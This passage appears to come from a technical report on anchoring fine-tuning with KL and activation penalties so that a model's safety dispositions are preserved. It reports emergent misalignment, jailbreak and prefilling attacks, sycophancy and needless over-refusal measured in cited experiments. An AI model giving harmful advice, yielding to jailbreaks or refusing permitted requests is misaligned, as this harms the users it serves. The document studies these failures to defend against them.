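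Some methods keep the task data but apply the penalty selectively. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a KL penalty that gives more weight to safety-related tokens. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), a separate critic model estimates how harmful the current training is, and the KL penalty grows with that estimate. Either method could make it easier for the medical assistant to learn a new drug dose than to stop refusing a harmful request. But medical data without harmful requests contains few refusals to protect.

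A KL penalty does guarantee something about behaviour on the prompts it covers. Suppose a judge scores the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, and the KL divergence between the two models' whole answers averages at most $\bar\kappa$. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the average score can then change by at most $\sqrt{\bar\kappa/2}$. For a divergence of 0.02 nats, that is 0.1. The limit doesn't carry over to plain chat if the penalty covers only training prompts in their training context. For a small weight change $u$, the average divergence is about

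$$\tfrac12\,u^\top F\,u,$$

where $F$ measures how strongly the outputs on the training prompts respond to each direction of weight change. A change that barely affects those outputs costs almost nothing, whatever it does to other prompts.

The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned from GLM-5.2 with a KL penalty weighted at 0.1. The model's developers think it is reasonable to expect the penalty to limit drift in refusals, but they say they haven't tested this rigorously.

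### Prompts from just outside the task

Soligo and colleagues avoided this conflict by computing their KL penalty on prompts from other fields. Their online research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how they made these prompts. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another field, such as finance, keeping the structure as similar as possible. The penalty covered both good and bad answers to these questions.

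Without the penalty, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. With it, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Mixing good advice from other fields into the training data worked less well. The model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. General misalignment fell to zero only once that share was down to about a twelfth, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

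A weaker KL penalty could also appear to succeed. The model gave no misaligned answers at first, but scaling up the fine-tuned weights revealed general misalignment, which the model had learned too weakly for it to show before. A developer who uses LoRA can run the same check with little extra work by multiplying the correction by a factor above one.

Parallel examples share the format of the medical data but not its subject. To guard against conditional misalignment triggered by the medical subject, the company could add harmful requests written as case notes, provided the reference model refuses them.

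### Text, chat and safety requests

General text is easy to collect, and the unlearning experiments showed that anchoring on it can preserve much of what a model knows. Ordinary chat adds the formatting tokens that accounted for much of the effect in some subliminal-learning experiments. It also helps keep the model from becoming too cautious. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes safety training with a KL penalty on harmless prompts and responses, meant to limit needless refusals.

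Anchoring on safety requests can take very little compute. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a single request protected refusals of similar requests. The researchers recorded the reference model's final hidden states once, before fine-tuning, so they didn't have to run it again during training. But emergently misaligned models typically still refuse explicit harmful requests, so these anchors may detect little of the misalignment. They also can't show whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests that look harmful, such as questions about lethal doses, so a safety set needs some of those as well.

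Long conversations matter for behaviour that appears only after several turns, such as the distress-like text that Gemma produced when a user kept rejecting its answers. One conversation of 8,000 tokens takes at least as much computation as 80 requests of 100 tokens. If the reference model wrote the assistant's side of a fixed transcript, the trained model always continues from the reference model's replies during training, but in use it continues from its own, and small differences can add up over the turns. The developer can avoid this by letting the trained model write the assistant's side and then comparing both models on the result, but this requires generating text during training.

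### What data selection adds

Kaczér and colleagues also tried adding harmless examples to the fine-tuning data instead of using a penalty. Without these examples, 25.29% of answers to general questions were misaligned after legal training. Random examples from a general instruction dataset, added at 5% of the fine-tuning data, cut this to 2.33%. Examples selected by perplexity gap, with refusals removed, cut it to 0.79%.

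The selection looks for answers that misaligned models find much less likely than an aligned model does. For a prompt $q$ with an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens, it starts from each model's average loss per token:

$$\ell_\theta(q,a)=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(a_t\mid q,a_{<t}).$$

Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, so a higher loss means higher perplexity. Kaczér and colleagues average this loss over several models that they deliberately made misaligned, none of them trained on the dataset they want to protect against. They then compare the average $\bar\ell_{\text{mis}}$ with the aligned model's loss $\ell_{\text{al}}$:

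$$s=\frac{\bar\ell_{\text{mis}}-\ell_{\text{al}}}{\ell_{\text{al}}+\varepsilon}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ stops answers with a very low aligned loss from dominating the ranking. Suppose one answer has losses of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones, and a short answer has losses of 0.02 and 0.12. Without $\varepsilon$ they score 0.5 and 5, so the short answer ranks first even though the gap between its losses is smaller. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ they score 0.33 and 0.19, so the short answer ranks second.

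Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on these refusals made answers to general questions less coherent, so the final version removes any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first ten words. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the four harmful datasets.

| Examples added | Misaligned, 5% added | Incoherent, 5% added | Misaligned, 20% added | Incoherent, 20% added |
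|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 18.1 |
| Random, dataset's answers | 2.2 | 18.5 | 1.2 | 29.6 |
| Random, original model's answers | 2.4 | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14.5 |
| Largest gap | 2.3 | 17.0 | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| Largest gap, refusals removed | 1.0 | 13.4 | 0.5 | 12.8 |

With 5% added data, selecting by the gap alone did no better than random choice, and it left 2.41% of answers misaligned on the legal data. Results improved only with the refusal filter. On Qwen2.5-32B, random examples left slightly fewer misaligned answers than filtered ones after legal training (3.21% against 4.01%), but more after medical training (11.33% against 7.89%). With 50% added data, the filtered examples did best on all four datasets. These are single runs, so the small differences mean little. Selection takes little compute, however. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes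 about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs.

These are training examples, not anchors, so it is an inference that the same selection would improve an anchor set. There is a mathematical reason to expect some benefit. If the reference model $\theta_0$ writes the answers, and $\theta'$ is a misaligned model, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_{\theta_0}}\big[\log p_{\theta_0}(a\mid q)-\log p_{\theta'}(a\mid q)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid q)\big).$$

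Apart from the division by length, the score's numerator then estimates the penalty that an output anchor would give the misaligned models on that prompt. Prompts with a large gap are therefore the ones where the anchor would most strongly resist known kinds of misalignment. For an activation anchor, the developer could instead rank prompts by the distance between the two models' activations. Neither ranking helps much if the next round of fine-tuning causes a kind of change that none of the misaligned copies show.

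### Who writes the responses

Coherence depended heavily on who had written the training answers. With 20% random examples, 29.6% of the model's general answers were incoherent when the training answers came from the dataset, compared with 14.5% when the original model had written new answers to prompts from the same dataset. On the 32-billion-parameter model with 5% added, the average rates of incoherence were 7.4% and 1.8%, respectively. Misalignment was about the same either way. Training on the model's own answers requires little change because the model doesn't have to imitate another writer.

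An anchor doesn't carry this risk in the same form, because it never trains the model to produce the text in the anchor set. The penalty is zero whenever the two models agree, whatever the text. The responses still determine where the models are compared. If the reference model writes them, the comparison happens at points that model would reach on its own. Responses from a dataset may contain sentences that neither model would write, and the penalty would then push the models to agree after those sentences.

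Reference-written replies also have a limitation: they rarely contain the beginning of a harmful answer, so they provide little information about what the trained model does once it has begun one. Soligo and colleagues' mixture of good and bad answers covers some of these cases. For the medical assistant, a reasonable set would be mostly reference-written replies, with some harmful openings added.

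A comparison of two anchor sets should also use responses of similar length, because the longer set may otherwise do better just by covering more tokens. In *An Emergent Mirage*, response length largely explained the near-instant recovery from misalignment. When the lengths matched and the meaning stayed the same, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### Choosing prompts for coverage

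We can use the coverage bound from the single-layer case to compare candidate anchor sets before any training. The bound requires the average squared component of the anchors' activations along each direction, which is their variance measured from zero. Suppose three perpendicular directions matter to a layer: how harmful a request looks, how clinical the text is, and how much it involves role-play. Set A has 1,000 explicit harmful requests, and set B has 1,000 prompts of mixed kinds.

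| Direction | Variance in set A | Variance in set B | Unseen harmful case note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Clinical text | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

For each set, divide the squared components of the unseen request by the variances, add them up and take the square root:

$$\text{A: }\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{0.96}+\tfrac{1}{0.01}+\tfrac{0.25}{0.03}}\approx 10.5,\qquad \text{B: }\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{0.40}+\tfrac{1}{0.30}+\tfrac{0.25}{0.30}}\approx 2.6 .$$

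If training leaves a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on either set, the layer's response to the case note can change by up to 0.52 under set A and 0.13 under set B. If the assistant refuses whenever the harm output stays above 0.7, and the reference layer's output is 1, the assistant is certain to refuse under set B but might not under set A. However, set B gives a slightly weaker guarantee on explicit harmful requests, where the response can change by up to 0.08 instead of 0.05.

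Adding 50 harmless case notes with components $(0,1,0)$ to set A raises the clinical variance from 0.01 to 0.057 and halves the factor, from 10.5 to 5.2. Adding another 50 explicit harmful requests instead raises the factor slightly, to 10.7. A developer can therefore build a set by repeatedly adding the candidate prompt with the largest factor under the current set. The calculation covers one linear layer with uncorrelated directions, so the set should also include prompts that combine features, such as harmful case notes, to activate neurons that respond only to the combination.

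Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that this kind of coverage matters in real models. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much of an evaluation prompt's activation lay in the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activations. At layer 32 of 64, this share explained 84% of the variation in how well the shifts on training prompts could reproduce the shift on the evaluation prompt. The share in random directions explained only 3%. The relation was much weaker at the last layer (26%) and when they averaged over all prompt tokens instead of using the last one (25% at layer 32). These figures are averages over three experiments on one model family, with harmful data and no anchor. They suggest that drift on prompts that overlap with the new training data will resemble the drift on that data, and so an anchor will have the most drift to prevent on those prompts.

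### Activations that no listed prompt produces

A developer can also change the activations directly instead of looking for prompts that produce them. Latent adversarial training searches for a small vector $\delta$ that makes the model misbehave when added to its activations, then trains the model to behave well despite it. The version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) adds $\delta$ only at prompt tokens, at four evenly spaced layers. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) limits $\delta$ to a length of 6, adds it at the embedding and layers 8, 16 and 24, and runs the search for 16 steps.

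In an anchor, the developer has to decide what the perturbed model should match. For one linear layer, the two choices are

$$\|W(h+\delta)-W_0(h+\delta)\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|W(h+\delta)-W_0h\|^2 .$$

The first penalty adds the same vector in both models and is zero if the layer hasn't changed. The second compares the perturbed model with the undisturbed reference, so even an unchanged layer has a penalty of $\|W_0\delta\|^2$. The first is closer to the purpose of an anchor, because the second trains the model to ignore the disturbance, which is a new disposition.

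For example, an ordinary penalty on explicit harmful requests misses a weight change that subtracts the clinical feature from the harm feature. Adding $\delta=(0,0.5,0)$ to the activations in both models makes their harm outputs differ by 0.5, giving a penalty of 0.25 even though the set contains no case notes. The search for $\delta$ concentrates on the most damaging directions, unlike random noise. The perturbation tests only the layers after the point where it is added, so detecting changes in earlier layers still requires real prompts. If medical training has to change the response to clinical text, the penalty also conflicts with the task again.

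Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, search for many perturbations at once. They add vectors at an early layer and train them to cause large shifts at a deeper layer. Each vector's shift should be consistent across harmful prompts and different from the other vectors' shifts. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests under all of these perturbations. On harmless prompts, a KL term pulls the perturbed model's predictions towards those of the original, unperturbed model, which is the second choice above.

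On Qwen2.5-7B, the average score for harmful compliance across seven kinds of jailbreak fell from 29.4 to 4.1, and to 10.2 with targeted latent adversarial training. Needless refusals rose from 5.6% to 12.5%, and to 21.5% with the targeted method. The variety of the vectors mattered more than their number, since the 64 most dissimilar vectors protected the model as well as all 512. Training on refusals without perturbation reached the lowest training loss but left the model much more vulnerable, which is evidence that perturbation adds protection that the same prompts alone do not provide.

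The prompts can be very different from harmful requests. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King et al., 2026) trained Llama-3-8B under perturbation to agree or disagree with 66 statements about character, such as "I choose words with care", without showing it any harmful requests. Its error rate on six unseen collections of harmful requests fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. One attack succeeded 26% of the time before this training, 6% after it, and 38% when the intended answers were reversed, so the content of the statements mattered and not just the perturbation.

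Perturbation can also weaken a model's other abilities. Le and colleagues report that standard latent adversarial training cut Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics from 75.4% to 45.8%, while their method left it at 73.7%. But their model still refused 97.3% of harmless requests written to look harmful, so some of its safety may come from refusing too readily. Both groups trained their models directly to be safe, so we can only infer from their results whether perturbed anchors would preserve an existing disposition through later fine-tuning.

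Nobody can list all the contexts that will matter later. After the company fixes its anchor set, a hospital may connect the assistant to patient records, give it a prescribing tool or use it in another language. Perturbing the activations reaches some states beyond the listed prompts, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations explore only local directions around the model's existing activations. A penalty on weight changes needs no prompts, but *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* describes one that treats every direction of change alike. It penalises useful changes as much as harmful ones, and harmful behaviour can return without the weights moving beyond a fixed distance. The company can estimate how far its anchors reach by leaving whole categories of prompt out of the set and testing on them, but this covers only categories that someone has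 already thought of.

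## Which layers, token positions and distance to use

The evidence favours comparing activations at several layers spread through the network, including the last, and at the response tokens as well as the end of the prompt. The distance at each layer should be relative to the usual size of that layer's activations, because otherwise a few very large values dominate it.

### The last layer alone

Lu and colleagues anchored only the final hidden state, because no later layer can turn it into a different answer. But matching that state adds little if the outputs are already anchored, and it leaves the earlier layers free to change.

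Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite photographs with two versions of LDIFS. Matching features at five points in the image encoder preserved accuracy on other datasets much better than matching only the last layer's features. Matching only the last layer also let the features at the earlier points drift. The paper reports these results only as curves, without exact figures, and only for this fine-tuning dataset.

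They made a similar comparison in another experiment, fine-tuning CLIP on three sequences of three datasets. Each sequence started with house numbers and ended with aerial scenes, with a different dataset in the middle. They compared LDIFS with older continual-learning methods, including Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which matches the old model's outputs, and Less-Forgetting Learning (LFL), which matches its last-layer features. The table averages the three sequences. Changes are in percentage points of linear-probe accuracy, relative to the best earlier model in the sequence.

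| Method | What it matches | Change on house numbers | Change on six other datasets | Accuracy on the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | Outputs | −3.93 | −4.13 | 93.98% |
| LFL | Last-layer features | −3.40 | −3.72 | 94.59% |
| LDIFS | Features at five points | −0.41 | +0.03 | 95.13% |

Matching several layers prevented nearly all the forgetting that occurred with the other two methods, and the model learned the final task at least as well. The paper's single-task experiments lacked this comparison with output matching. However, the older methods differ from LDIFS in other details too.

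These results are consistent with Lu and colleagues' success with the last layer, because their test requests resembled the anchors and needed only the same output, a refusal. Mukhoti and colleagues tested kinds of images entirely different from the fine-tuning images, and classifying them may depend on early features that hardly matter for the fine-tuning images. A penalty on several layers, including the last, covers both cases.

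### Middle layers

Researchers often look for refusal and character traits in the middle layers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found their misalignment features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Kaczér and colleagues used layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B to test preventive steering, which relies on a single direction. That direction, the evil persona vector, is the difference between the model's average activations when it answers questions under an "evil" system prompt and under a helpful one. They added the vector to the activations during fine-tuning, to make training less likely to move the weights in that direction, and removed it afterwards.

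At the chosen strength, steering reduced general misalignment by an average of 96.6% across the four harmful datasets. A weaker setting was more selective on the medical data, cutting misaligned general answers from 19.75% to 2.50% while barely changing the rate of bad medical advice (52.57%, compared with 51.73% without steering). The KL penalty that preserved medical learning equally well cut general misalignment only to 10.25%. On the legal data, even the weaker setting reduced in-domain learning from 22.73% to 13.67%.

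One direction in one middle layer can therefore control much of emergent misalignment. But the method isn't an anchor, and it can interfere with other kinds of training. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy was 90.7% without steering, 66.0% with weak steering and 38.3% with strong steering. Kaczér and colleagues report results only for layer 20, so they don't show that a middle layer works better than an early or late one.

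The failure of Lu and colleagues' intermediate anchors suggests that anchoring a single middle layer would also require freezing or constraining the later layers. Freezing them limits what the model can learn.

### Many layers at once

Irpan and colleagues' copying test supports matching activations at many layers. They copied in activations from a version of the question that left out the user's opinion. Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 49% of the time without copying, 65% with copying at layer 20 alone, and 86% with copying at all layers.

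Attention can explain the difference. Once the researchers replace the activations at layer 20, all later layers process the prompt from clean activations. But when the model writes its reply, each layer attends to the prompt's activations at that same layer, so the layers before 20 can still retrieve the user's opinion. Copying clean activations at every layer removes nearly all the ways the opinion can reach the reply.

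The paper is inconsistent about which positions this test covered. Its text describes copying at every prompt position, but a figure caption limits the copying to the tokens that both prompts end with. If only those tokens were copied, the opinion itself could still affect the reply. Irpan and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the remaining 14%, along with factual errors.

In a separate experiment, they trained the same model with ACT but updated only the second half of its layers. It avoided sycophancy 60.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% when they updated every layer. Its accuracy on unmodified questions was slightly higher, at 60.0% compared with 58.6%. They conclude that the circuitry behind sycophancy is not confined to the later layers. This experiment varied which layers were updated but kept the penalty on all of them, so it provides little evidence about which layers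 a penalty should cover.

### Layers chosen for the task

The layers that change most during fine-tuning may depend on the new task. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that internal changes were concentrated in layers 28 to 32 for code and finance and in layers 18 to 22 for medicine. Most of the change came within the first 50 to 250 training steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data raised the attack success rate from 4.5% to 14% for medicine and to 81% for finance.

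The paper's defence has two parts. One searches for small perturbations that push the model's outputs away from the reference model's, and uses the KL divergence between them as its training objective. The other, RepAnchor, is an activation anchor on the most vulnerable layers, which gives more weight to the layers that drift more. A simple version of such a weighting is

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\|h_{\theta,\ell}-h_{\theta_0,\ell}\|^2,\qquad w_\ell\propto 1-\mathrm{CKA}_\ell,$$

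where CKA is a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure. If CKA is 0.998 at one layer and 0.988 at another, the second layer gets six times the weight.

With both parts, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time after fine-tuning on code, 2.0% after finance and 4.0% after medicine. The score on HumanEval, a test of programming ability, was also higher than after ordinary fine-tuning (0.780 against 0.720). These results don't show what the activation penalty contributes alone. The KL part could account for most of the effect, especially since the paper attributes the loss of safety to the model's outputs rather than its internal representations. A researcher could test this by training models with each part separately and comparing them at equal task performance. Another useful control would be RepAnchor with the same total weight spread evenly over all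 layers.

Choosing layers by their drift also requires a trial run without the anchor for each new task. A company that reused its finance settings for the medical assistant would anchor layers 28 to 32 and miss the layers where the medical changes were concentrated. Anchoring evenly spaced layers avoids the risk of reusing a selection that doesn't fit the new task.

### Prompt tokens and response tokens

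The last prompt token takes the least compute to anchor. Its final-layer vector determines the first token of the reply, and by that point the model has processed the whole request. Zhang and colleagues' overlap measure also predicted activation shifts much better at the last prompt token than when they averaged over the whole prompt.

But this position covers only the start of the reply. An assistant could begin with a neutral sentence or a refusal and then give harmful instructions. Activations on the prompt also can't reflect a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the start of the reply. An anchor must include response tokens to cover these cases. Kaczér and colleagues' persona vectors, which come from averages over response tokens, are further evidence that these positions carry information about traits.

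Earlier prompt tokens matter because the model attends to them when generating the reply. But they are numerous, so including them can dilute the penalty. Suppose an anchor has 400 prompt tokens and 100 response tokens, and fine-tuning shifts only the activation at the last prompt token, by a distance of 10. The squared distance there is 100, but the average over all 500 positions is 0.2. If the developer gives that token a tenth of the total weight, the penalty becomes 10. The developer could also give extra weight to the first few response tokens, because they often determine whether the model refuses.

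An activation anchor could also use the token weights from the KL penalty in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, although a model may detect a harmful request before the position where it generates the refusal.

ACT matches activations only on the tokens that its two prompts share at the end. In early experiments, matching all positions led to what Irpan and colleagues call "divergent behavior". They don't explain the cause, but the words in a jailbreak have no counterpart in the plain request, so matching by position would train the model to represent one word as if it were another. The shared ending avoids this problem, and it always contains at least one token because every prompt ends with the same marker. Irpan and colleagues also left out response tokens so that training wouldn't depend on replies that could go out of date. An ordinary anchor runs both models on identical text, so every position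 has an exact counterpart and the developer can include all of them.

### Squared distance and very large activations

Squared L2 distance is simple and, unlike a distance measured along a few chosen directions, responds to every change in a vector. Its main problem is that it gives more weight to layers with longer vectors. Residual stream vectors usually get longer from layer to layer because each layer adds to them. If a typical vector has length 10 at an early layer and 100 at a late one, a 10% change adds 1 to the penalty at the early layer and 100 at the late one, so an anchor that sums over both layers mainly constrains the late one.

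Individual coordinates differ even more. In many language models, a few values in the residual stream, called massive activations, are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, often at the first token. Suppose one coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional vector is 1,000 and the others are about 0.2 in size. A 1% change in the large coordinate adds 100 to the squared distance, while a shift of length 5 in the other coordinates, about 40% of their combined length, adds only 25. Training would then reduce the penalty mainly by holding the large coordinate steady, whether or not it matters for refusals.

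The developer can leave out the first token, whose activations can't depend on the rest of the prompt anyway. Large values at other positions require a different remedy, such as dividing each coordinate by its usual spread on ordinary text:

$$d(h,h_0)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(h_i-h_{0,i})^2}{s_i^2+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of coordinates, $s_i$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $i$ in the reference model, and $\varepsilon$ prevents coordinates that hardly vary from receiving very large weights. This scaling gives drift in an early layer the same weight as proportionally equal drift in a late layer.

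### Cosine distance

Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors. This suits transformers fairly well, because most current models normalize a vector's length before each attention and MLP step. Length still matters somewhat, because each later addition to the residual stream is smaller relative to a longer vector.

LDIFS in its original form is close to a cosine penalty. Mukhoti and colleagues scale the features at each of the five points to length 1 before comparing them, and for vectors of length 1,

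$$\|u-v\|^2=2-2\cos(u,v).$$

Each point therefore contributes at most 4 to the penalty, however large its features are.

Cosine distance doesn't solve the problem of massive activations. In the earlier example, reversing the sign of every ordinary coordinate would leave the cosine at 0.9997. Mukhoti and colleagues also join all the tokens of an image into one vector before scaling it. In a language model, a single token with a very large activation could then dominate the cosine. Suppose the first token of a 500-token text has length 1,000 and every other token has length 13. Even if the other 499 vectors all turned perpendicular to their original directions, the cosine of the joined vectors would be 0.92 and the penalty about 0.16. Scaling each token separately avoids this and would give an average penalty of nearly 2.

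### Why CKA can stay high while safety falls

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall structure of two sets of activations. Put each model's activations on the same prompts into a matrix, one row per prompt, and subtract the average of each column to get $A$ and $B$. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\|A^\top B\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F\,\|B^\top B\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the experiments of *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, the mean CKA stayed above 0.988 even though attacks became far more successful. The paper infers from this that the failure lies in the outputs and not in the representations. That inference is weak, because CKA misses several kinds of change that could affect refusals.

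CKA subtracts each model's average activations, so it misses any shift that is the same on every prompt. If fine-tuning pushed all activations away from refusal by a constant amount, CKA would still be exactly 1. Minder and colleagues found such constant shifts in narrowly fine-tuned models, and adding them to a model's activations changed what it wrote. CKA also stays at 1 if all the activations rotate together, even though this can change the output completely if the later layers remain fixed.

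Directions with little variance count for even less in CKA than in squared distance. Suppose the activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, with variance $k$ along one that reflects the topic and variance 1 along one that reflects harm. If fine-tuning erases the harm direction and leaves the other unchanged, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2+1}}.$$

For $k=6.4$, the harm signal could account for 14% of the total variance and disappear completely, and CKA would still be 0.988. For $k=100$, CKA would be 0.99995.

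CKA is useful for comparing separately trained networks, whose coordinates need not correspond. A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the reference model, so its coordinates already correspond, and a direct distance uses that correspondence. RepAnchor uses a direct distance for its penalty and CKA only to weight the layers, but the CKA weighting could still underweight a layer whose main change is a constant shift.

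### Distance in a chosen subspace

A developer who knows which directions matter can measure drift along those directions alone. Peng and colleagues do this with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They train the autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, 30% from ordinary web text and 70% from harmful prompts that the original model refuses, so that its features will reflect refusal. Before fine-tuning, they record the values of the safety-related features on a separate set of harmful prompts. At each training step, they run some of these prompts through the model and penalize the squared change in those values. They argue that constraining the whole activation vector would make the new task harder to learn.

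Their autoencoder keeps only the $K$ strongest features and sets the others to zero. If drift pushes a safety feature out of the top $K$, the penalty increases but can't directly restore the feature, because the feature's gradient is zero.

The larger risk is the one that Ustaomeroglu and Qu encountered, in which misalignment returned through directions outside the chosen subspace. A compromise is to penalize all drift lightly and drift in the subspace more heavily:

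$$\|\delta\|^2+\mu\,\|P^\top\delta\|^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the drift vector and the columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Consider again a drift of constant length 35 whose component along the refusal direction grows from 5 to 20. Plain squared distance stays at 1,225. With $\mu=10$, the penalty rises from 1,475 to 5,225, so training can no longer rotate the drift towards lost refusals for free. A mistake in choosing the directions also does less damage than under a pure subspace penalty, because the rest of the activation is still anchored.

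### Why λ cannot be copied between papers

The same activation drift can give penalties that differ by a factor of millions, depending on how the code adds it up. Suppose a text has 500 tokens, the anchor compares five layers of width 4,096, and every activation vector has a norm of 15 and a squared drift of 4.

| How the loss adds up the drift | Penalty before weighting | λ | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
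| Sum over everything, the LDIFS formula of Kaczér and colleagues | 10,000 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| Average over layers and tokens, as in ACT | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Each layer scaled to length 1, then summed, as in the original LDIFS | 0.09 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Average over layers, tokens and coordinates | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

A weighted penalty of 10,000 would overwhelm a task loss of typically around 1 per token. Since Kaczér and colleagues' penalty had no visible effect, their code probably averages over all the numbers it compares, as standard squared-error functions do by default. That would give a penalty of about 0.001, as in the last row.

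ACT's loss weight of 0.0001 is not a useful guide for anchors either. Irpan and colleagues trained with the ACT loss alone, using AdamW, an optimizer that cancels most of a gradient's overall scale, so multiplying the loss by 0.0001 changes the training steps much less than one would expect. The weight matters much more in an anchor, where the gradient of a task loss points in a different direction.

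A developer has to choose $\lambda$ by testing how different values affect the model. Mukhoti and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 100 and chose 10 because it generally gave the best results on held-out data from the new task. They acknowledge that a value chosen this way may not be the best for preventing forgetting. A developer using an anchor therefore also needs to measure at least the disposition it is supposed to protect.

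Comparing the gradients of the task loss and the anchor can narrow the range of $\lambda$ before a full search. The comparison doesn't work at the first step, because the two models are still identical and the penalty and its gradient are both zero. The developer can train for about 100 steps without the penalty, measure both gradients, and choose values of $\lambda$ that make the anchor's gradient, say, a tenth, a third or the full size of the task's. If most of the damage happens within the first 250 steps, as *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports, a penalty that becomes strong only after a large drift will act too late.

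### What the comparison costs

Storing the reference model's activations takes a lot of space. For 1,000 anchor prompts of 500 tokens each, a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, at 2 bytes per number, produces

$$1{,}000\times500\times32\times4{,}096\times2\ \text{bytes}\approx131\ \text{GB}.$$

Storing the full logits for an output anchor takes almost the same amount, 128 GB for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. If the unembedding matrix stays frozen, the developer can store only the final hidden states, which take 4.1 GB, and recompute the logits when needed. Storing hidden states from six layers takes about 25 GB, and storing the final hidden state at only the last token of each prompt takes 8 MB.

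With LoRA, the developer can avoid storing the reference activations by running each text a second time with the LoRA corrections switched off. Only the current batch's activations then have to fit in memory. For a batch of four 500-token texts, the reference activations at all 32 layers take about 0.5 GB. Comparing every fifth layer, as Kaczér and colleagues do to save memory, reduces this to about 0.1 GB.

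Kaczér and colleagues assume that fine-tuning on a text takes nine times as much compute as one forward pass, so the extra pass adds about 11% when the anchor prompts are the training examples. Separate anchor prompts take more compute because the trained model also has to process them and compute gradients, so the total increase is about 11% even if the anchor set has only a tenth as many tokens as the training data. Full fine-tuning has no corrections to switch off, so the developer needs either stored activations or a second copy of the model, which takes about 16 GB for 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each.
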